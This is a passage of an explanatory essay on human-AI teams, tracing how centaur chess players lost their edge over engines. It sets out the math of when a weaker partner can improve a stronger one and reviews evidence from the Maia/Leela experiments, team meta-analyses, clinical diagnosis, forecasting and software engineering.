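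The dates don't entirely fit Edwards's account. He wrote that neural networks had changed engines "in just the past two years", but 90% of the games in the final that began in 2015 were already draws. Ordinary engines and better databases probably eliminated most of the ways to win, and neural networks then eliminated one of the last.

Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States in correspondence chess, made the best case for the human contribution. He told Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that copying an engine would earn a player a fairly good rating but would not take them to the top. He listed candidate moves by type, starting with pawn moves, then knight moves and so on. He made the engine examine moves that neither he nor it had considered, played the lines forward, and went back to look for alternatives. Above all, he studied opponents' past games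 for openings that nobody had properly tested against them.

Morrow was still using the computer he had bought in 2008, so faster hardware does not explain his results. That is reasonable evidence of skill, though his opponents were other people with engines. He was also sure that AlphaZero, a neural-network program from Google's DeepMind, would not beat him in a correspondence game. He may have been right, but avoiding defeat would not show that he added strength to his engine, because an unaided engine with days to search each move might also have drawn.

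He said that draws were increasing because players had effectively solved some openings, and that centaur correspondence chess "won't last much longer" before a careful player could never lose.

### Why the advantage shrank

The best-supported explanation for why people stopped adding strength to chess engines is that the engines improved. A human can correct an engine only when it is wrong and the human has some way to notice. Stronger engines made fewer mistakes, and humans less often had a way to notice them.

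Opening preparation shows this most clearly, since 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins against engines in 2014 came with White. Thomas Zipproth, who makes an opening book called Cerebellum, wrote in the 2017 thread that about a year and a half earlier he had noticed he could repair any troublesome opening by letting an engine calculate and then adding the critical lines to his book. The exceptions were very closed positions, some endgames, and fortresses (unbreakable defences set up by the weaker side), but these were too rare to matter much. An unaided engine with such a book gave a well-prepared human far less to exploit.

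A human operator also uses up clock time. With 15 seconds added for every move, an engine that plays 20 moves straight from its opening book gains five minutes. A person entering the moves would use part of that time.

People also make slips. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists 15 games, out of 435 in the Freestyle Battle, that a blunder or accident decided or distorted. In seven of them, somebody entered the wrong move or slipped with the mouse. In three others, a player resigned or left a game that was not clearly lost; one of them had panicked under time pressure and wrongly assumed he had blundered. Engines were at fault in three more, two through bugs and one through a bad move by Stockfish that Nickel could not reproduce.

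Delays and slips can't explain the decline by themselves, because people were just as prone to them in 2005. They matter more when a person has less to add to the engine's play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 games a person saves five points the engine would have lost but loses two through delays and slips, for a net gain of three. If a better engine would have lost only one of those five points, the same person would leave the team one point worse off. Zipproth similarly warned in 2017 that mouse slips and lost connections would "dominate the engine results" because so few other games had a winner.

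Correspondence chess helps to separate the two explanations. A player with days for each move can easily spare a minute for data entry and has time to check for slips. Human ideas still became much less productive in correspondence play, a decline that better engines can explain but slow or careless handling mostly can't.

The third explanation is that draws hide any remaining difference. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, as Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, believed. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that three-quarters of the games in his 1886 match had a winner, compared with fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. The column attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

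In 2014, centaurs won 24 of their 37 decisive games against engines. The table below shows how draws affect measurement by keeping that ratio fixed and changing only the share of draws. The last column gives the number of games needed for such a lead to reach 1.96 standard errors.

| Share of draws | Centaurs' score | Rating gap | Largest possible gap, if centaurs won every decisive game | Games needed |
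|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (2014) | 55.7% | 40 | 141 | about 110 |
| 89% (2017) | 51.6% | 11 | 38 | about 390 |
| 98% (recent correspondence events) | 50.3% | 2 | 7 | about 2,200 |

If 98% of games are drawn, a team that won all the others would be rated only seven points above its opponent. A tournament of ordinary size could not show whether the human made the team slightly stronger or weaker.

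Centaurs and engines played about 300 games against each other in 2017, too few to detect an 11-point advantage reliably. The missing lead therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit from playing as a centaur, and the people who still believed in one could have been right. But a benefit that changes so few results has little practical value in chess, whatever its cause.

Fewer draws would give a clearer answer. Zipproth suggested starting every game from sharp openings such as the King's Gambit, in which White gives up a pawn early for attacking chances. Ozymandias objected that in an ordinary tournament too much would depend on who got a favourable opening against a weak opponent. A match between one centaur and one engine would avoid this problem if they played each opening twice, swapping colours. The engine would also need the same hardware as the centaur.

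## When can a weaker partner improve a stronger one?

A large gap in strength does not by itself make the weaker partner useless. The amateur in Althöfer's 3-Hirn experiments was a much weaker player than the two programs he chose between, and the combination still played better than they did. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that a team does better than its best member would alone. If S is the score from a game, or 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is

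E[S_team] > max(E[S_human], E[S_machine])

where E stands for the average over many games or decisions of the same kind.

A weaker partner improves a stronger one only if the team scores higher than the stronger partner would alone. A club player who consults an engine will play far better than before, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) classes that as "augmentation", because the engine might have played even better alone.

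### Rescued and spoiled decisions

Suppose the machine is the stronger partner, and the team always follows a recommendation on which both partners agree. The team's results can then differ from the machine's only when the partners disagree and the team sides with the person. If the person was right, the team has rescued a decision that the machine would have got wrong. If the machine was right, the team has spoiled a good decision. Therefore

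team accuracy − machine accuracy = share of decisions rescued − share of decisions spoiled

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that under these assumptions the team beats both partners if and only if it rescues more decisions than it spoils. In four of the seven sets of clinical decisions they examined, clinicians spoiled more decisions than they rescued, and the teams did worse than the AI alone.

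For a team to outperform the machine alone, the person must sometimes be right where the machine is wrong, and somebody must be able to tell when. Whoever chooses between conflicting recommendations is the arbiter. In a centaur, the human usually both forms an opinion about the best move and decides whether to trust it over the engine's. Althöfer's amateur was only an arbiter. Günes made an arbiter's mistake in 2014, when he had the winning queen check among his candidate moves but chose the other one.

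### How the odds change as the machine improves

Imagine a decision with two options, one of them right. The machine chooses correctly 70% of the time and the person 60%. Their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong than at any other time. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cases:

- both are right: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- only the machine is right: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
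- only the person is right: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- both are wrong: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

The partners disagree 46% of the time. The machine is right in 28% of all cases and the person in 18%, so the odds favor the machine by about 1.6 to 1 when they disagree. An arbiter with no other information should therefore always follow the machine, and the person then adds nothing to the team. An arbiter who always knew which partner was right would fail only when both were wrong, and would reach 88% accuracy.

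If the machine improves to 95% while the person stays at 60%, only the machine is right in 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 of decisions, and only the person is right in 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. When they disagree, the odds in the machine's favor rise to about 12.7 to 1. Even a perfect arbiter would add only three percentage points, taking the team to 98%.

A quicker way to get the same odds is to divide the machine's odds of being right by the person's. For the better machine that is (0.95/0.05)/(0.6/0.4) = 19/1.5, or 12.7. This is a special case of a rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982 for combining independent experts. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains that the best method is to weight each expert's vote by the logarithm of that expert's odds of being right. With only two voters, the heavier vote always wins, so the pair does no better than its stronger member. Weighting can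 help a larger group. Three people who are each right 60% of the time should, if they all agree, outvote the 70% machine, because 1.5³ is about 3.4 and the machine's odds are only 2.3. Outvoting the 95% machine would take eight such people in agreement.

A single person can still help if the arbiter has some evidence about the particular case. As an invented example, suppose the arbiter notices a warning sign, such as a locked pawn structure, in 60% of the disagreements where the person is right and 20% of those where the machine is right. The sign is three times as common when the person is right, which is enough to outweigh the odds of 1.6 to 1 in the machine's favor. Siding with the person whenever the sign appears corrects the machine's errors in 0.6 × 0.18 = 10.8% of all decisions and introduces errors in 0.2 × 0.28 = 5.6%. The team's accuracy rises from 70% to 75.2%.

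With the 95% machine, the same policy corrects 1.8% of decisions and spoils 7.6%, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89.2%. The arbiter reads the positions as well as before, but the machine is now wrong so rarely that most of the warning signs appear when it is right. A sign would justify an override only if it were at least 12.7 times as common when only the person is right as when only the machine is right.

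### When both partners make the same mistakes

Assuming that the two partners make independent errors is optimistic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both depend on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Something similar probably happens in chess, since players who prepare their openings with engines will pick up some of the engines' mistakes.

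Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for how often both partners are wrong. If e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e_H × e_M + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

A correlation of zero is the independent case. The table below repeats the earlier example with a modest correlation of 0.2. The person is still right 60% of the time.

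| Machine's accuracy | Error correlation | Only the person is right | Only the machine is right | Odds favouring the machine | Accuracy with a perfect arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 18.0% | 28.0% | 1.6 to 1 | 88.0% |
| 70% | 0.2 | 13.5% | 23.5% | 1.7 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 95% | 0 | 3.0% | 38.0% | 12.7 to 1 | 98.0% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.9% | 35.9% | 41 to 1 | 95.9% |

The correlation barely changes the odds in the more even team. In the unequal team it removes most of the cases in which the person could have helped, and at a correlation of about 0.28 it removes all of them. At the opposite extreme, the person is right every time the machine is wrong. Even then, the 95% machine would be right in 40 disagreements per 100 cases and the person in 5, or 8 to 1, because someone who is wrong 40% of the time raises so many mistaken objections. Different blind spots therefore give the arbiter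 more chances to correct the machine, but hardly make those chances easier to identify.

Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation threshold above which, they argue, no rule based on the partners' confidence can produce complementarity. Their simple formula for this threshold holds only when both partners are close to guessing, so it does not apply to strong engines.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how far people and machines share their errors in image recognition. They had 145 people and a set of neural networks identify the objects in 4,800 distorted photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. (These figures describe the partners' underlying confidence, so we can't use them directly in the formula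 above.) Because a person and a machine differed more than two machines did, pairing a machine with a less accurate person sometimes worked better than pairing it with a second machine.

The benefit appeared only when the person and the machine performed at similar levels, within a fairly narrow range. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that this range would be wider, but still limited, if human and machine judgements were completely uncorrelated. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore teamed people with language models that were only slightly better at the task.

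### Why confidence is a poor guide

The arbiter can't safely side with whichever partner is more confident, even if both are calibrated, which means that 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are right. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, any fixed rule for combining calibrated confidence levels will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same partner.

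Calibration describes a partner's answers as a whole, but the arbiter only has to choose when the partners disagree. Suppose a person is 90% confident in each of 100 decisions and gets 90 right. The machine agrees with the person on 85 of them, all correct, and disagrees on the other 15, which include all ten of the person's errors. The person is perfectly calibrated over the 100 decisions but right in only a third of the disagreements.

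Peng and colleagues allow one exception, in which one partner can safely make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct errors it is certain about. This works because a calibrated partner who is completely certain is never wrong, but 95% certainty is not enough. Otherwise, either the partners' errors must be independent or the arbiter must know something about how their judgements relate to each other and to the truth. That knowledge usually comes from a record of both partners judging the same cases.

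Explanations from the AI may not help the arbiter either. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants in which human–AI teams beat both the person and the AI working alone. Adding explanations, however, gave no significant improvement over displaying the AI's confidence. The explanations raised the teams' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad.

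### Maia and Leela

These examples concern single decisions with two possible answers. A chess game has dozens, each affecting the next, and a move can be slightly better or worse as well as right or wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested whether complementarity is possible under these conditions by building a centaur entirely out of software.

Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced the human with Maia, a program trained only on human games to predict what a person would play. They used a version that imitates strong amateurs rated 1900. Maia's partner was Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Neither program searched ahead. If they agreed on a move, the team played it; otherwise, an arbiter picked one of the two moves. The opponent was a version of Stockfish limited to a very shallow search.

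Each team played 1,000 games, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. The table gives the average score per game for the team in which Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The last column converts each score into a rating gap using the Elo formula.

| Who chose the moves | Score per game | Rating relative to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | −106 |
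| Maia alone | 0.400 | −71 |
| Team with an expert arbiter, shallowest search | 0.478 | −16 |
| Team with an expert arbiter, best result | 0.501 | +1 |
| Team with a trained arbiter | 0.544 | +30 |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 0.799 | +240 |

Choosing between the two programs at random produced a score between Maia's and Leela's, so variety alone did not help. With every other arbiter, the pair scored higher than either program did by itself.

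The expert arbiter was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever recommended move it rated higher. Letting it search deeper made little difference. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, but no version of it got the team much above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the likely reason is a "curse of knowledge". The expert evaluates each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, so it may choose a move that wins only with an exact follow-up, which Maia and Leela then fail to find.

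The trained arbiter started with no chess knowledge and never received its partners' recommended moves as input. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein collected positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed, played out the game from each recommended move, and recorded the results. The arbiter learned from these results to predict which partner to trust in a given position. It did significantly better than the expert, which fits the finding by Krakowski and colleagues that experience with engines, but not human chess ratings, predicted success in centaur chess.

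Shoresh and Loewenstein then examined what the trained arbiter had learned. Its network gave more weight to occupied squares than to empty ones, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had shown it how the pieces move. It gave no special weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would recommend. Some knowledge of chess therefore seems to have been useful, but the arbiter apparently chose between the partners based on the position, without working out which move was better.

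This knowledge does not seem to reduce to a rule that a person could memorise. In the early 1980s, Kopec and Bratko found that computers were better at tactical problems and people at positional ones, especially those involving pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked 15 features of this kind, including the number of pawn groups, the material on the board and the freedom of the king. The arbiter tended to trust Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer attacking moves, but every difference was small. A trained weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time, while a neural network that combined them in more complicated ways raised the team to 0.47.

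### What happened in the unequal teams

Shoresh and Loewenstein next kept Maia unchanged and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5.

With the first of the stronger Leelas, both the expert and the trained arbiter still improved on Leela alone, and this time the expert did better. With the other two, neither arbiter improved on Leela alone. The oracle still improved the team considerably, even with the strongest Leela.

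The oracle succeeded even though it rarely chose Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner contributed through a few decisions that mattered a great deal. Such decisions are hard to learn from because a training set will contain very few of them among the many disagreements in which Leela was right. As in the two-option example, once Leela is usually right, a small error in comparing the two moves is enough to make the expert worsen more decisions than it improves.

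The oracle had a copy of the opponent, which no real arbiter could have. At each disagreement it tried both moves, let the stronger partner play out the rest of the game against that copy, and chose the move that led to the better result. A full oracle would examine every possible sequence of later choices and might score higher, so 0.80 is a lower limit on what perfect selection could achieve.

But some of the oracle's gain may have little to do with human-like knowledge. Anyone who could see how a game would end after each of two reasonable moves would do better than the players suggesting them, even if both players were similar machines. Giving the oracle two versions of Leela to choose between would show how much Maia adds. Until someone runs that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap between the oracle and the other arbiters comes from human-like knowledge that the other arbiters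 fail to use.

Maia is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that it shared several human habits, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not the usual human reluctance to move pieces backwards. Unlike any serious player, it does not calculate ahead. Leela also played without searching, so the partners in even their most unequal team were probably closer in strength than a club player and a modern engine with time to think. The trained arbiter learned from many games played by one pair of partners against one opponent, and a new team would have to train its own.

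The partners also could not talk to each other, which may have hurt the team more than any of this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that people and AI systems who exchange information can settle on an answer that neither initially proposed. Discussion also helped pairs of people in an experiment described in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*. They looked for a faint visual signal and talked it over whenever they disagreed, and their joint decisions were better than those of the better partner alone. Real centaurs work more like this. Edwards beat Lobanov with an idea of his own that his engine had checked, and a team that could only choose between two finished recommendations might never have found it.

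A different design might make the arbiter's job easier. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had an AI system limit the actions a person could choose from. The person does not have to know when to trust the system, because the system controls how much freedom the person has. They report that this can produce complementarity in tasks that involve a series of decisions. However, the person cannot choose the right action if the system has excluded it.

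The experiment suggests that the centaurs of 2017 may have lost their lead over engines while they still had a few good ideas, because they could no longer tell them from the bad ones. Tournament results could not have distinguished this from running out of useful ideas altogether. A team that could not tell which of its ideas were good would score higher by following the engine every time, even though some of the human's objections were correct.

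## Do human–AI teams lose their edge outside chess?

Outside chess, people working with an AI system usually do better than they would alone, but worse than the stronger partner would alone. When the AI is stronger, adding a person tends to lower performance. In some exceptions, the person supplied something the machine lacked.

### The 2024 baseline

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Each had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The 74 papers covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

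Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples,

g = (team's average − better partner's average) / standard deviation of the results

Across all the experiments, the teams scored lower on average than the better partner alone, with a g of −0.23. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gap of 2.3 points. The teams did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64.

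| Comparisons | Team against the better partner (g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from fixed options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to establish that those teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets the partners split the job, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person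 then picked an answer.

Results differed most according to whether the human or the AI was stronger. One group of researchers in the sample used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the teams 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the teams 90%.

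Both tasks offered about the same room for improvement. If the partners' errors were independent, someone who always knew which partner to believe would have reached 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, about 14 or 15 points above the better partner. The bird-watching teams scored nine points above the better partner, while the review-reading teams scored four points below. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the teams improved only on the task where people needed less help.

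Results varied widely around these averages. Almost all of that variation came from real differences between experiments, and the factors in the table explain only part of it. The method is also slightly biased against the teams. The researchers compared each team with whichever partner had scored higher, and when two scores are close, the higher one is often partly luck. This bias can't explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was clearly better.

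### Feedback, and a larger set of experiments

People may have done badly in these experiments because they had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). They found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, without practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. ZackS, by contrast, had practised extensively with engines before the 2005 tournament.

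Teams that received feedback had an average g of +0.12, compared with −0.17 for teams that did not, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with g at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The +0.30 figure rests on 24 comparisons, and its range of plausible values includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

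Feedback can also improve a team without making the person useful. In three experiments, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning to defer brings the team up to the AI's level of performance but not above it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis with newer experiments from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. There was almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again beat people working alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better partner (g = −0.35). Removing eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20, so there is no good reason to think that teams have got worse since 2024.

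AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different family of models check samples of the same size. That agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong figures among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are small, but it is somewhat reassuring that the new result is similar to the earlier one, which people compiled by hand.

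Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, so people who read only the headlines of this research will get too favourable an impression of teams.

### Doctors with and without AI

One result in medicine resembles late centaur chess. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Researchers randomly assigned some to use a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT) alongside the usual reference sources, and the others to use those sources alone. Graders scored their reasoning, and the median was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could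 easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it, but the doctors who did have it gained almost none of that advantage.

The AI has also done well on records from real patients. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports a Harvard comparison based on 76 emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis 67% of the time using the information available at triage, when patients first arrive, compared with 50–55% for the doctors. With more detailed information, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%. The model's lead over the top of the doctors' range shrank from about nine patients to about two, which is only weak evidence that it did better with the extra detail.

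Microsoft's diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, had a much wider lead. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It scored 83%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), but the test was a simulation.

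Three newer trials can measure how much AI helps doctors. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, evaluated difficult cases with or without AI. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, compared AI-assisted care with usual care for complex heart patients. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) had each physician diagnose five cases unaided, then again with either the internet alone or the internet and a specialised model. To measure how much doctors help the AI, researchers would also have to test the AI alone on the same cases.

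Reviews that compare doctor-AI teams with AI alone find no reliable benefit from adding the doctor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more from the AI than senior ones did. Teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's answer together than when they made their own diagnosis first.

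*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians became substantially more accurate with the agent's help, but sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Their unaided accuracy varied widely depending on how common the disease was, but with help it was between 47% and 50% in all three frequency groups. The physicians may have relied on the agent for most of their answers, which would bring their results close to its own.

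In September 2026, drawing on research of this kind, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal predicted in the medical journal JAMA that by 2030 AI working alone would probably outperform doctors who use AI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* lists the five tasks they had in mind: taking a patient's history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Neal Khosla runs a company that treats patients with AI. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays come from people with a financial interest in what they recommend, but he considers the prediction entirely possible.

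John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, raised the stronger objection that many of the studies behind the prediction were simulations. A paper published in Nature in February 2026 found that most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge. In these studies, "AI alone" means an AI that starts after people have done part of the work. In a written case, somebody has already questioned the patient, decided which findings matter and put them into words. Even in the Boston comparison, the model worked from vital signs and a nurse's note, and could not see how the patient looked or behaved.

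### Forecasting

This problem is less likely to arise in forecasting, because the answers do not exist yet and an AI forecaster can do its own research. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

The gap closed sooner than that on some measures. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also finished second and fifth in a field of hundreds, with humans third and fourth.

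A win in one tournament is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the ZackS result showed in chess. When hundreds of entrants predict the same events, whoever finishes first has probably had some luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compared tournament results to exhibition matches. It also noted that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the "human" entrants in the cup may have been closer to centaurs. The final ranking doesn't show whether a person working with the winning system would have improved its forecasts.

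In principle, a person has a better chance of helping here than in chess, because forecasts can be averaged and moves can't. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically has a good record, unlike leaving a person to choose between them. Let s_H and s_M be the typical errors of the human and the machine (the square roots of their average squared errors), and ρ the correlation between those errors. The average squared error of a simple average of their forecasts is

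(s_H² + s_M² + 2ρ × s_H × s_M) / 4

As an invented example, suppose the machine's typical error is 1 and the person's is 1.2. If the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives a squared error of 0.91, so adding the weaker forecaster cuts the machine's squared error by 9% without anyone having to decide which forecast to believe. If the correlation is 0.8, the result is 1.09, which is worse than the machine alone. Even the best weighting, with about 8% on the human forecast, would then cut the squared error by only 0.3%.

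So the value of a human forecaster depends on making different mistakes from the machine. That difference may be hard to maintain, since AI forecasters use much the same news as people do, only more of it. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the company's own superforecaster knows the systems will surpass him. Schwarz sells such systems, but his company still employs a human forecaster, so it also has reason to know what he adds.

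People may keep an advantage for longer on conditional forecasts, which bear directly on policy. These estimate how likely something is if something else happens first, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the current systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. This was only their impression, because they were still preparing a new test.

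### A short centaur phase for software?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has compared programming to the history of centaur chess. He said that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking an AI's chess moves could beat an AI or a person playing alone, but that AI no longer needs the person. "We're already in our centaur phase for software," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*. He thought demand for software engineers might rise during this phase, but that the phase might be "very brief".

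Amodei has the order of events roughly right, though the centaurs' early advantage was less clear than he suggested. The chess history also doesn't support the word "brief", since any edge centaurs had in 2005 took about a decade to disappear. The centaur phase in software would be short only if AI improved faster at programming than engines did at chess, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

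In early 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) judged this largely true of Anthropic itself. But the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of whether people still improve the result. Centaurs, too, mostly played moves that their engines had suggested.

A better sign is how often people have to step in. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents still often needed human help with long tasks. A full comparison would weigh that help against the work people spoiled by interrupting the agents and the hours they spent supervising them. Long tasks give people more chances to help, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but they also give an improving agent more chances to find its own mistakes first.

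For AI systems that do scientific research, the argument still relies heavily on evidence from other kinds of work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites the 2024 meta-analysis when it warns that research teams will not automatically gain from combining people and AI. Most of the experiments in that analysis involved short decisions with a known right answer, whereas a research project can take months and includes deciding which question to ask. The review recommends planning who does what, and not keeping a person in the loop as a formality.

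### Hybrids that might last

Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, argue that in many fields the future belongs to centaurs. Their best evidence comes from work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients at risk of readmission. The experts were clearly worse than the algorithm, but a model that combined the algorithm with their intuition did better than the algorithm alone. Given the 2024 meta-analysis, we would not expect this result.

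The explanation may lie in how the two were combined. In Saghafian and Idan's centaurs, unlike those in chess, the person does not have the final word. The model learns from human judgements but limits their influence. It can use a clinician's hunches as evidence where they have proved informative and largely discount them where they haven't. The clinician therefore doesn't have to judge when to overrule the algorithm, which people did badly in the hotel-review experiment.

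Saghafian and Idan's definition is also much broader than the one used in chess. They attribute much of the success of language models to training on human feedback, which they regard as a move towards centaurs. If that counts, a system could be a centaur even when no person is involved in using it. The Mayo result supports using human judgement as an input, but gives much less support to having a human make the final decision.

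A person can also contribute by observing something that never reached the AI. An emergency doctor who sees that a patient is grey and sweating can help by reporting this to the AI, even if the AI is better at diagnosis. This kind of help could survive a long period of AI progress because it does not depend on the person's skill keeping up with the AI's. It would end if cameras and other sensors began to supply the same information, or if the AI learned to ask for it. The person also does not need to be a specialist. Prasad imagines an AI working with a local nurse chosen for a good bedside manner.

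In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this result needs testing in further experiments. The earlier analysis found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

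### One sequence or many?

These results partly fit a common sequence in which people first outperform the machine, then the team does best, and finally the machine does better alone. We would expect the 2024 split between stronger humans and stronger AI if different tasks were at different stages. But each of those experiments measured performance at only one time, and chess remains unusual in having comparable contests over many years. The hotel reviews and the birds also show that AI with the same accuracy can be at different stages on two tasks, depending on how good people are at each.

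A profession contains many such tasks. Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, accepts in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* that AI is approaching or exceeding doctors at diagnosis, but he thinks doctors are still better at deciding what to do next. He gives the example of two 68-year-old men just diagnosed with early-stage prostate cancer. The right treatment for each depends on more than the diagnosis. Eastern Eye's report on the Harvard study seems to contradict him, since the AI scored 89% on treatment plans and the doctors 34%. They could both be right, because a plan that is excellent for the patient described on paper can still be wrong for the actual patient, who may care more about avoiding side effects than about living slightly longer.

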